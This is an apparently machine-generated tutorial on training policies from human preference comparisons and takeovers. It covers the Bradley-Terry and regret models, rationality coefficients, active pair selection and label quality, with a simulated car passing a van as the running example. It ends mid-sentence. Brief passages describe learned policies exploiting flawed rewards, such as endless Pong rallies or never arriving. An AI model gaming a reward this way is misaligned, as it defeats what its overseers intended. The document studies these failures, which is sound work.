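# Training a policy from human preference comparisons and from human takeovers

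## Two ways a person can correct a learning system

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's judgments instead of a scoring formula that an engineer wrote in advance. It suits tasks where people easily recognise a good result but struggle to define one, such as driving considerately, folding a towel or answering a question well. The judgments take many forms. For example, a person can compare two things the system did and say which was better, or watch the system act and take the controls when it is about to go wrong. The second is called a takeover, though many papers call it an intervention.

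Comparisons became famous through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods that played a decisive role in the training of large language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023). Takeovers belong mostly to research on robots and self-driving cars. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that one can read a person's improvement on a behaviour as a comparison between the improved version and the original. A takeover can then be treated as a preference for the person's action over the system's, so it makes sense to ask which kind of preference the system learns more from.

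### A car and a parked van

Suppose a simulated car is learning to drive along a street where a parked van blocks half the lane. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained a car in a driving simulator called MetaDrive, and the numbers below come from their set-up. The *state* is all the information the car has at one moment, which in their case is 259 numbers from its sensors. The *action* is what the car does next, given by two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Ten times a second, the policy produces an action and the simulator computes the next state. The resulting chain of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch of it is a *segment*, or clip.

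A *reward* is a number that grades one action in one state. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory τ, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later ones count for less, gives its return:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise the expected return, but someone has to write the reward, and that is difficult. A reward of one point per metre travelled favours squeezing past the van at full speed. With a heavy penalty for contact as well, the safest way to get a good score may be to stop behind the van forever.

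### The same lesson, taught twice

A person can teach the car to give the van more room by comparing two recorded clips of its earlier attempts. If the car's mirror almost touches the van in one clip and the car leaves a metre of space in the other, the person clicks on the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to modern neural networks. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each answer produced a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), made up of the two clips and a label μ that put all its weight on the preferred one. If the person found the clips equally good, the label split the weight evenly. The database left out pairs that the person marked as impossible to compare.

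To teach the lesson by takeover, the person holds a gamepad and watches the car live. When the policy is about to carry straight on, the person takes control and steers out. Cai and colleagues keep the state and the person's action as a small demonstration. They also record a preference, in that state, for the person's action over the one the policy had proposed.

| | Ordinary comparison | Takeover pair |
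|---|---|---|
| Data record | clip 1, clip 2, label | state, person's action, policy's action |
| With the van | ten steps close to the van; ten steps with a metre to spare; "clip 2" | van ahead, car in mid-lane; steer out and slow down; hold straight and speed up |
| Source of the preferred behaviour | the policy | the person |
| Starting point | usually a different state for each clip | one state for both actions |
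| Rejected behaviour | really happened | often only proposed |

Both records are *preference pairs*, which consist of two behaviours and a label for the preferred one. In an ordinary comparison, the system produced both behaviours and the person only chose between them.

Human takeovers of robots produce records with the same structure but longer entries. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store the robot's camera and joint readings, the next 30 actions the robot carried out after a person stepped in, and the 30 actions the policy had predicted from the same physical position. At 20 actions a second, the corrected motion and the rejected plan each last one and a half seconds.

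Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people. They treat each correction as better than the motion it replaced, without assuming that it was the best available. For example, a driver who takes the wheel late may have to swerve to avoid a van, which is better than hitting it but still a poor way to pass one. They also record when the person stepped in, because someone who lets the car run for five seconds before intervening has made some judgment about those five seconds too.

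### Copying a driver, and where copying breaks down

The simplest way to use a person's driving is *behaviour cloning*, supervised training that teaches the policy to reproduce recorded actions. For each recorded state s and human action a, training lowers −log π(a | s), which raises the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action.

A careful driver passes the van with a metre to spare every time, so the recordings contain hardly any other states. If the cloned policy steers slightly too far towards the van, the car has only ninety centimetres to spare. No demonstration covers that position, so the policy's output there is a guess, and a bad guess takes the car to a position even less like those in the demonstrations. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts by itself is called *distribution shift*. The textbook *Principles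 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it covariate shift.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the policy errs at a given step in the states an expert visits, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of a run, where no step costs more than 1. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

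The bound contains T squared because the policy has T chances to err and a single error can spoil up to T steps. At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving has T = 1,200. With one error in ten thousand steps, isolated errors would add about 0.12 to the cost of that minute, whereas the bound on the added cost is 144. This is a worst case, but in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

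Ross and colleagues trained a learner to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. The researchers then let the learner drive and had the expert supply the right steering for the states it reached, a procedure they named DAgger. After 15 rounds, with one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off.

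Copying can still work well when the demonstrations are broad. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned about 3.3 hours of an autopilot's driving in another simulator, using systematically chosen routes and starting each recording slightly off the lane's centre. The car then drove for hours without a collision. However, it was alone on the road and received the lane's centre line from the simulator's map, and Kieto reports the result as an observation, not a controlled measurement. In MetaDrive, where traffic was heavier, Cai and colleagues cloned 20,000 steps of human driving, and their car never reached its destination and covered 16 percent of the route on average. The two results can both be right, because a car on an empty road has far fewer ways to end up in an unfamiliar situation.

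Comparisons and takeovers both reduce the problem because they bring human judgment to states that the policy reached through its own driving. A takeover supplies an action for that state, while a comparison only ranks the policy's own attempts. If the car hit the van in both clips, the comparison doesn't reveal how to avoid it. But comparing clips takes no driving skill. Few people could have steered a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip by hand, yet Christiano and colleagues taught one to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons.

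### Learning a reward first, or skipping it

A person who compares two clips doesn't specify a correct action, so the policy has no action to clone. The older method of learning from comparisons has two stages. The first fits a *reward model*, a network that assigns a reward to every state and action, so that the preferred clip in each pair tends to get the higher total. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the two totals into a probability of preference. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize this estimated reward. In practice, the stages alternate or run at the same time, and people judge new clips as the policy changes.

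Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a car in the video game Enduro to keep level with other cars, a goal the game does not score. Training took roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. So few comparisons were enough because people judged only a small sample of clips and the reward model graded everything else. Across their main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. Kaufmann and colleagues add that this method also lets engineers evaluate the reward model separately from the policy.

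There are reasons to skip the reward model. It is trained to predict people's choices, but reinforcement learning then uses it to drive a policy towards behaviour that may be unlike anything in the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of trial and error, which is safe in a video game but dangerous in a real car beside a real van.

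The alternative is a *direct preference update*, which changes the policy using preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred behaviour more probable relative to the rejected one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this approach as almost unused for a long time, until work on language models revived it. Takeover pairs suit it well because each pair compares two actions in the same state, and a policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Cai and colleagues combined such an update with behaviour cloning. After 10,000 steps of driving and 12 minutes of running time, their car completed 76 percent of its test drives.

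### What it would mean to teach more

A takeover requires more effort from a person than a click. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a user study in which twelve people answered preference questions and another twelve corrected a robot by moving its arm. The first group rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, and the second rated it at 31.7. The study found no evidence that the questions were mentally harder. Using a gamepad takes less effort than moving a robot arm, so the gap is probably smaller for the car, but the person with the gamepad also has to keep watching while nothing goes wrong. A takeover pair is worth the extra effort only if the system learns more from it than from an ordinary comparison, which can be measured per label, per minute of human time, or per step of the system's experience.

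A takeover seems to provide much more information per label than a comparison. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, while a person at the wheel specifies an amount of steering and an amount of acceleration. The difference is larger with text, because a person who writes a summary specifies every word. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used both kinds of label: people wrote some summaries themselves and, for others, chose the better of two that the model had produced. Counting bits overstates the difference, though, since many of them record incidental details of wording or of how someone held the wheel.

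To be informative, a comparison must also vary something the person cares about. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyzes a simple model in which a person cares about one of N features and the system does not know which. A comparison that varies one feature has a 1-in-N chance of varying the right one. Otherwise the person is indifferent and the answer is noise, as when two clips differ only in smoothness and the person cares only about distance from the van. With a single candidate feature, comparisons work better than demonstrations however error-prone the person is, provided that a demonstrator could also have chosen a middling option. With several candidates, which method works better can depend on how often the person errs.

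The order could reverse when measured *per minute of human time*, because comparisons are quick. Christiano and colleagues report three to five seconds per answer, so a person judging short clips gets through 12 to 20 a minute. For takeovers, it is harder to decide which minutes to count. Cai and colleagues report 2,900 steps of human control out of 10,000, but their supervisor was watching for all 10,000. Jiang and colleagues give each method they compare five correction episodes, which is a fair way to compare training methods on takeover data but a poor measure of human time.

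*Per step of the system's experience* means per state and action the policy goes through in training. Enduro took 4 million frames and MetaDrive took 10,000 steps, but this 400-fold difference is very little evidence that takeovers are better, because the games, goals and sensors all differ. The choice of unit matters even within a single method. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the system more per clip but less per frame. They also remark that a system's practice is often far cheaper than a person's time. That is true in a simulator, where the car can hit the van a thousand times and use only some electricity. On a street, even one collision is unacceptable, so a method that needs fewer steps may be better even if it takes more of a person's time.

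## Modelling a choice between two behaviours

To learn from a person's choice of the better of two clips, a training method needs a rule that connects the choice to numbers. Almost every method of learning from comparisons uses the same rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in *Biometrika* in 1952, in an article on ranking items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

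The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one number, its score r. The probability that a person prefers A to B, written P(A ≻ B), depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. An equivalent version gives each item a positive strength w, whose logarithm is the score, and sets the probability to w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so we cannot determine the zero point of the scores from comparisons.

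In practice the choices are known and the scores are not. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the negative log-likelihood over all pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(A ≻ B) + μ₂ log P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the label's weights on A and B. Suppose the current scores put A ahead by 1. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. The next training step raises the chosen behaviour's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to how unexpected the choice was (0.27 for A, 0.73 for B). The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out that Elo ratings in chess use the same update.

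The model assumes that a single number can capture everything a person cares about in an item. Choices must therefore be transitive, meaning that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C. The model also fixes the size of that majority, because score differences add. If 73 percent choose A over B and 73 percent choose B over C, each score difference is 1, so A scores 2 more than C and 88 percent must choose A over C. The model also assumes that noise depends only on the score difference. Two clips one point apart should be equally easy to judge whether they differ by a crash in plain view or by the wheels briefly touching a kerb.

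Unanimous choices are a separate problem. If everyone asked chooses A, a larger difference in reward always fits slightly better, so no finite difference fits best. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this easily happens by accident when there are few labels. For example, if 80 percent of people prefer A, three people asked separately will all choose A about half the time. Engineers usually prevent the problem in reward models by restraining their training, but a direct preference update lacks this protection.

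### Which questions are worth asking

Some comparisons are more informative than others. *Fisher information* measures how much one answer is expected to narrow down an unknown quantity. For the score difference in a Bradley-Terry model, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. After n answers, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly 1/[n p(1 − p)], which gives the last column below.

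| Score difference | Probability of choosing A | Fisher information | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 89 |

An answer about a near-tie is more than five times as informative as an answer about a pair three points apart. If the car hits the van in one clip and passes it cleanly in the other, everyone can guess the answer, so there is little point in asking. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) goes further and argues that close decisions are necessary, because nobody can work out exactly where a person would change their mind without seeing what they do near that point.

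However, a near-tie is only useful if the two clips differ in something the person may care about. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the van, the information a comparison gives about a weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in that feature. The ideal comparison therefore sets a large gain in one feature against a large loss in another, such as a fast, tight pass against a slow, wide one. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to choose comparisons for language-model reward models, and describes the same balance between exploring varied responses and avoiding trivial comparisons.

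People also make the most mistakes on near-ties. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips of simulated robots and chose the one that did the task better. Their choices matched the true ranking less often as the difference in return shrank. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers the gap could be chance, though it agrees with the robot result. The researchers excluded the slight preferences when training their reward model, whereas selecting comparisons by Fisher information would favour near-ties.

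Mistakes alone don't justify discarding near-ties. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts that people will choose the worse clip almost half the time when the scores are almost equal, and the figure of 0.25 accounts for this. The case for keeping near-ties fails only if people make more mistakes than the model predicts, perhaps because they stop looking carefully when two clips seem alike. A separate drawback is that difficult questions can frustrate users. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) cites earlier findings of this with robots, and proposes choosing questions that are both informative and easy to answer.

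### The rationality coefficient

Some people answer more consistently than others, and the same person may be careful in the morning and careless by the afternoon. A *rationality coefficient* β adds this to the model:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either item, and as β grows they choose the better one more reliably. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this form on the grounds that, if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, this distribution assumes the least about everything else.

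With the coefficient β included, an answer provides β²p(1 − p) of information about the score difference. Halving β reduces the information from a near-tie from 0.25 to about 0.06, less than a third of the 0.20 from a one-point difference judged with full attention. Whether to ask about near-ties therefore depends on how quickly attention declines as clips become more alike, and that has to be measured with real people.

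*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) treats β as a property of each comparison and separates questions that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Suppose the car passes the van equally smoothly in two clips, but in one a pedestrian is just visible behind the van. Viewers who miss the pedestrian will split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model then gives the clips nearly equal scores, although anyone who noticed the pedestrian would have a strong preference. More labels of the same kind don't help, because a large difference that viewers see poorly produces the same votes as a small one they see clearly.

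The effect of a wrong β depends on what else fixes the scale of the rewards. A reward network trained only on comparisons can compensate for a doubled β by halving all its rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The error matters when the system chooses from a fixed list of possible rewards, or when it combines feedback from several people or of several kinds.

For example, suppose a person wants the car to keep its distance, and the system starts by giving equal probability to that goal and to speed. Each question offers a clip of a wide, slow pass and a clip of a tight, fast one, and each goal scores its preferred clip one point higher. If the person's true β is 1, they choose correctly 73 percent of the time and have about a one in eight chance of getting three or more of five answers wrong. After three wrong answers and two right ones, the odds in favour of speed are 2.7 to 1 if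 the system assumes β = 1, which a few more answers can easily correct, and 148 to 1 if it assumes β = 5.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds in simulations that guessing a person's rationality level, β, too high does more harm than guessing it too low, and recommends guessing low when in doubt. If a person never makes mistakes, their true reward remains a best fit at any β, so a low guess does little harm. With a high guess, one mistake can make the true reward look exponentially less likely. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that comparisons alone can't reveal β, because the choices depend only on the product of β and the score difference. β can instead be calibrated by telling people what to value, measuring how often they choose accordingly, and fitting β to the result. In the simulations, calibrating with five answers for each of four known rewards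 worked about as well as knowing the true β.

To account for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people follow the Bradley-Terry model 90 percent of the time and choose at random otherwise. No choice then has a probability below 0.05, so a single accidental click adds at most about 3.0 to the loss. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, there is no limit to how much it can add.

Neither approach can correct mistakes that most people make in the same direction. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) built comparisons from questions that provoke known errors of judgment, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, the language model answered 42.4 percent of test questions correctly before this training and about 1.7 percent after it, whichever fixed β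 they used. When a second language model lowered β for comparisons where the chosen answer looked biased, accuracy after training was 67.6 percent. The labels were artificial, and the improvement depended on how well the second model recognised bias. For types of bias it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion. In its simulations, including one with a car, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the learned reward far more than the irrationality itself did. If a person looks only a few steps ahead but the system models them as considering the whole route, it will infer that they don't mind whatever lies at the end.

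### Cycles, rankings, ties and single labels

Uneven attention can also produce choices that no set of scores fits. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B and B is truly better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. With one choice of numbers, 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C and 88 percent prefer B to C. The majority is right about each pair, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin.

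A simple test for this problem is to add up the log-odds of each choice, log(p / (1 − p)), around a loop from A to B to C and back to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits exactly only if the total is zero for every loop. Here the total is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing applied the idea to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more circularity than sampling noise would explain.

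*General preference models* drop the requirement of a single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response by a list of numbers, v, and replace the score difference with

s(A, B) = ⟨R v(A), v(B)⟩

Here R rotates pairs of coordinates by 90 degrees and the brackets denote the inner product. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. Three responses spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle, where each beats the next with probability 0.70. If each list contains only a score and a constant, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues report almost perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. But a cycle has no best item, so there is no longer a reward to maximise. Some methods instead look for a policy that does well against any competing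 policy.

Other extensions change the kind of answer a person can give. The *Plackett-Luce* model covers rankings by treating them as a series of choices: the person picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three clips,

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = [exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C))] × [exp r(B) / (exp r(B) + exp r(C))]

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 this is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. For two items it is the Bradley-Terry model.

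Some models give "no difference" its own probability. One version gives choosing A a weight of exp r(A), choosing B a weight of exp r(B) and a tie a weight of ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2), then divides each weight by their sum. The constant ν represents how readily people call a tie. At ν = 1, all three answers are equally likely when the scores are equal, and a tie still has an 18 percent chance when one score is 3 higher than the other. Most work on learning from preferences uses a simpler method that labels a tie as half a preference for each behaviour, which pulls the two scores together.

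Sometimes a person sees only one behaviour and marks it good or bad. For this case, researchers have borrowed from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. The theory measures an outcome z from a reference point and assigns it the value zᵃ if it is a gain and −λ(−z)ᵃ if it is a loss. An exponent a below 1 means that each further gain or loss matters less than the last, and λ above 1 means that a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. KTO, a method for training language models on good-or-bad labels of single outputs, keeps the reference point and the separate weights for good and bad, but replaces the power function with a logistic one.

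### Summed reward or regret

When the items are clips of driving, it is not obvious what their scores should measure. The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made, is that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the car acts as well as possible, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a clip is

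regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

and the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

If the environment is deterministic, the intermediate terms cancel, and the regret is the best possible return from the clip's start minus the sum of the rewards in the clip and the best possible return from its end.

The two models can predict different choices in the example of the car and the van. Suppose the car loses 1 point every second, 1 more for each second it drives across the centre line, and 20 if it hits the van, which also ends the run. Two clips start from the same place and last two seconds. In one, the car holds straight until it can no longer avoid the van, which it will hit a second later. In the other, it steers out around the van and has three seconds of clear road left.

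| | Hold straight | Steer out |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward in the clip | −2 | −4 |
| Best return possible from the end | −21 | −3 |
| Best return possible from the start | −7 | −7 |
| Regret | 16 | 0 |

If people compare summed reward, 88 percent will prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash, but if they compare regret, almost everyone will prefer the clip in which it steers away.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rewards for driving a delivery van around a grid. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 57 percent for people's actual choices under the regret model and 54 percent under summed reward. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. With training sets of roughly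 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With 180 or more, both always did.

Another weakness of summed reward is that adding a constant to every step's reward changes no preference between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from one of +1. If the run ends when the van reaches its destination, a policy trained on the first reward learns to get there quickly, but one trained on the second learns never to arrive. Regret avoids this problem because it depends on which actions are best, and adding the constant changes which ones are.

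Regret is harder to compute, since V\* and Q\* depend on the reward the system is trying to learn. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the calculation by expressing regret in terms of the policy's probabilities. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good action, which is less plausible for tasks they don't know well.

People may also judge a clip by how it happened to turn out. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, the decision was bad but the outcome was good. The overtaking still has high regret, because Q\* averages over everything that might have happened. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes regret from a third model, based on how much a clip's actual outcome improved the driver's prospects. When participants in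 the study were taught to compare clips by either summed reward or regret, their choices moved towards the model they had been taught. When they then switched to an unfamiliar task, only the training in summed reward still had a measurable effect, possibly because regret was too tiring to work out. The best model of preference therefore depends partly on the instructions people receive.

The case for regret is stronger for takeovers. A takeover pair in Cai and colleagues' simulator compares two actions that each last a tenth of a second, and holding straight incurs no extra penalty in that time. The person takes control because of what would happen afterwards. Since both actions start from the same state, V\*(s) cancels, leaving the claim that Q\* is higher for the person's action than for the policy's.

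## Collecting ordinary preference comparisons

Before collecting comparisons, researchers must decide what people will compare, which pairs they will see and what counts as better. These decisions affect what the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, they told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The robot did better with human labels than with error-free labels computed from the task's own reward, apparently because of that instruction.

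### Episodes, segments and responses

People can compare whole episodes, which are complete runs, or short segments cut from them. An episode shows the outcome, but its single label applies to every action in it. If a car gives a van plenty of room and then runs a red light, a vote against that drive counts against both actions. Segments narrow down what the person disliked and take less time to judge. Using segments, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had used whole episodes, with less than ten times as much human time.

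The researchers chose the clip length by timing people as they compared clips. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, and with longer ones, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in the proportional range, which were 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Some clips were still hard to follow, which may be why the policy never learned to finish the first level of Qbert from human labels.

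On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Human labels for these games often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer error-free labels, so mistakes, inconsistency and uneven labelling had about the same effect as losing 2,200 labels per game.

With language models, people usually compare full responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so their 36 pairs carry at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.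 When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the same response appeared in as many as eight updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting.

Work on language models that carry out long research tasks has returned to comparing whole episodes. *OffSeeker* (2026) scored several complete runs of each task and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. It kept a pair only if the preferred run had a strictly higher score, which left about 21,000 pairs.

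### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. *Active selection* uses the current model to look for pairs whose labels will be informative. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) proposes allocating questions in proportion to their Fisher information, which favours pairs where the model's predicted preference probability is near 50 percent.

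A prediction of 50 percent can mean that two clips are equally good or that the model hasn't learned enough to compare them. To distinguish these cases, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. If all three predict 50 percent, this suggests that the clips are about equally good. If they predict 10, 50 and 90 percent, they can't all be right, so a label would be useful. The researchers drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *ActiveDPO* (2025) measures uncertainty with the language model's own gradients, so the selection accounts for how a label would change the model being trained.

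Active selection has some theoretical support. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) constructs a problem in which choosing prompts at random leaves the policy worse than the best one by a constant amount. The problem is deliberately hard, and results with real language models have been less encouraging.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct preference update. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and other models supplied the labels. Random selection gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. With GPT-5 as the labeller, for example, the trained model beat the model it started from 54.7 percent of the time after random selection and 49.0 percent after active selection. Each round of labelling and training took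 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still protect fragile models from collapse. In one test of harmlessness, a small model lost 9.6 points of accuracy on general benchmarks when trained on random pairs and none when trained on selected ones. But in a test of instruction following, a different model lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Each figure is an average of three runs, so one failed run could account for either result.

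The experiment also does not settle whether near-ties are worth collecting, because the method it tested picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of responses that the policy scored furthest apart.

For direct preference updates, the quality of the preferred response seems to matter more than how close the two responses are in quality. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied one side of the pair at a time. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with reference answers and the score is corrected for length. Before preference training, the model won 12.7 percent of the time. With the worst response always rejected, improving the preferred response from "low" to "best" raised the win rate after training from 25.8 to 36.5 percent.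 When the best response was always preferred, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent whichever response was rejected.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar result. It compared several ways of choosing a third of the pairs to keep, and keeping those with the highest average scores worked best.

This advice and the advice to ask about near-ties apply to different training methods, so they don't conflict. A near-tie between two bad responses helps a reward model estimate their scores, and reinforcement learning can then search for something better than either. A direct update doesn't search, and raises the probability of whichever bad response won. Consistent with this, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) found in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that poor responses in the data hurt DPO more than they hurt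 reinforcement learning with a reward model, though in a very small language model.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the two considerations by multiplying the quality gap between two responses by the weight the pair would have in the update. This weight is largest when the policy does not yet favour the better response.

Pan and colleagues also tried pairs in which the preferred response was fixed and the rejected one came from the current policy, as in takeover pairs. DPO then did little better than imitating the preferred responses. Its win rates were 37.6 percent on one dataset and 19.0 percent on another, compared with 35.8 and 18.7 percent for imitation.

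### Writing the instructions

Christiano and colleagues gave people a sentence or two about each task and an order of priorities. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height mattered only to break ties. People judging Atari games had to play the game for five minutes beforehand.

The instructions also told people to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. This effectively asked people to compare the clips by summed reward instead of regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that teaching people a preference model shifts their choices towards it, so the wording should match the model that the training method assumes.

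Criteria can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers used to judge the result. The researchers also dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text.

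### Checking the labels

The most common check is to give the same pair to several people and measure how often they agree. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement. InstructGPT's labellers, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and each person independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

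agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 72.6 percent gives e = 0.16, and a perfect reward model would then match 84 percent of individual labels. But the same rate could arise if 45 percent of pairs were obvious to everyone and labellers split evenly on the rest, in which case even a perfect model would match only 73 percent. The actual reward models matched 72.4 percent of choices by labellers from the groups they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of choices by other labellers. They had considerable room to improve if the first account is closer, but almost none if the second is. Labelling some pairs many times would help to show which account is closer, because it would reveal which pairs split people evenly.

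People may disagree about a comparison because some are careless or because their tastes differ. Asking them the same question again helps separate these causes, since a careless person contradicts their own earlier answers, while someone with unusual taste repeats them and disagrees with everyone else. If three of five people choose A over B, the label can give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, which keeps more information than a majority vote.

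*Ties* need their own button. Without one, people have to guess, and the guesses look like disagreement. Christiano and colleagues also offered a "can't tell" button, which they asked people to use only when truly confused. They expected many ties in a pole-balancing task, where the pole had often fallen over in both clips. The reward model can still learn from ties as long as they aren't too common. A rising share of ties may mean the policy's behaviour has become too uniform to compare.

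*Position bias* is a tendency to choose the left-hand clip, or the first response, regardless of content. It adds a constant b to the Bradley-Terry model:

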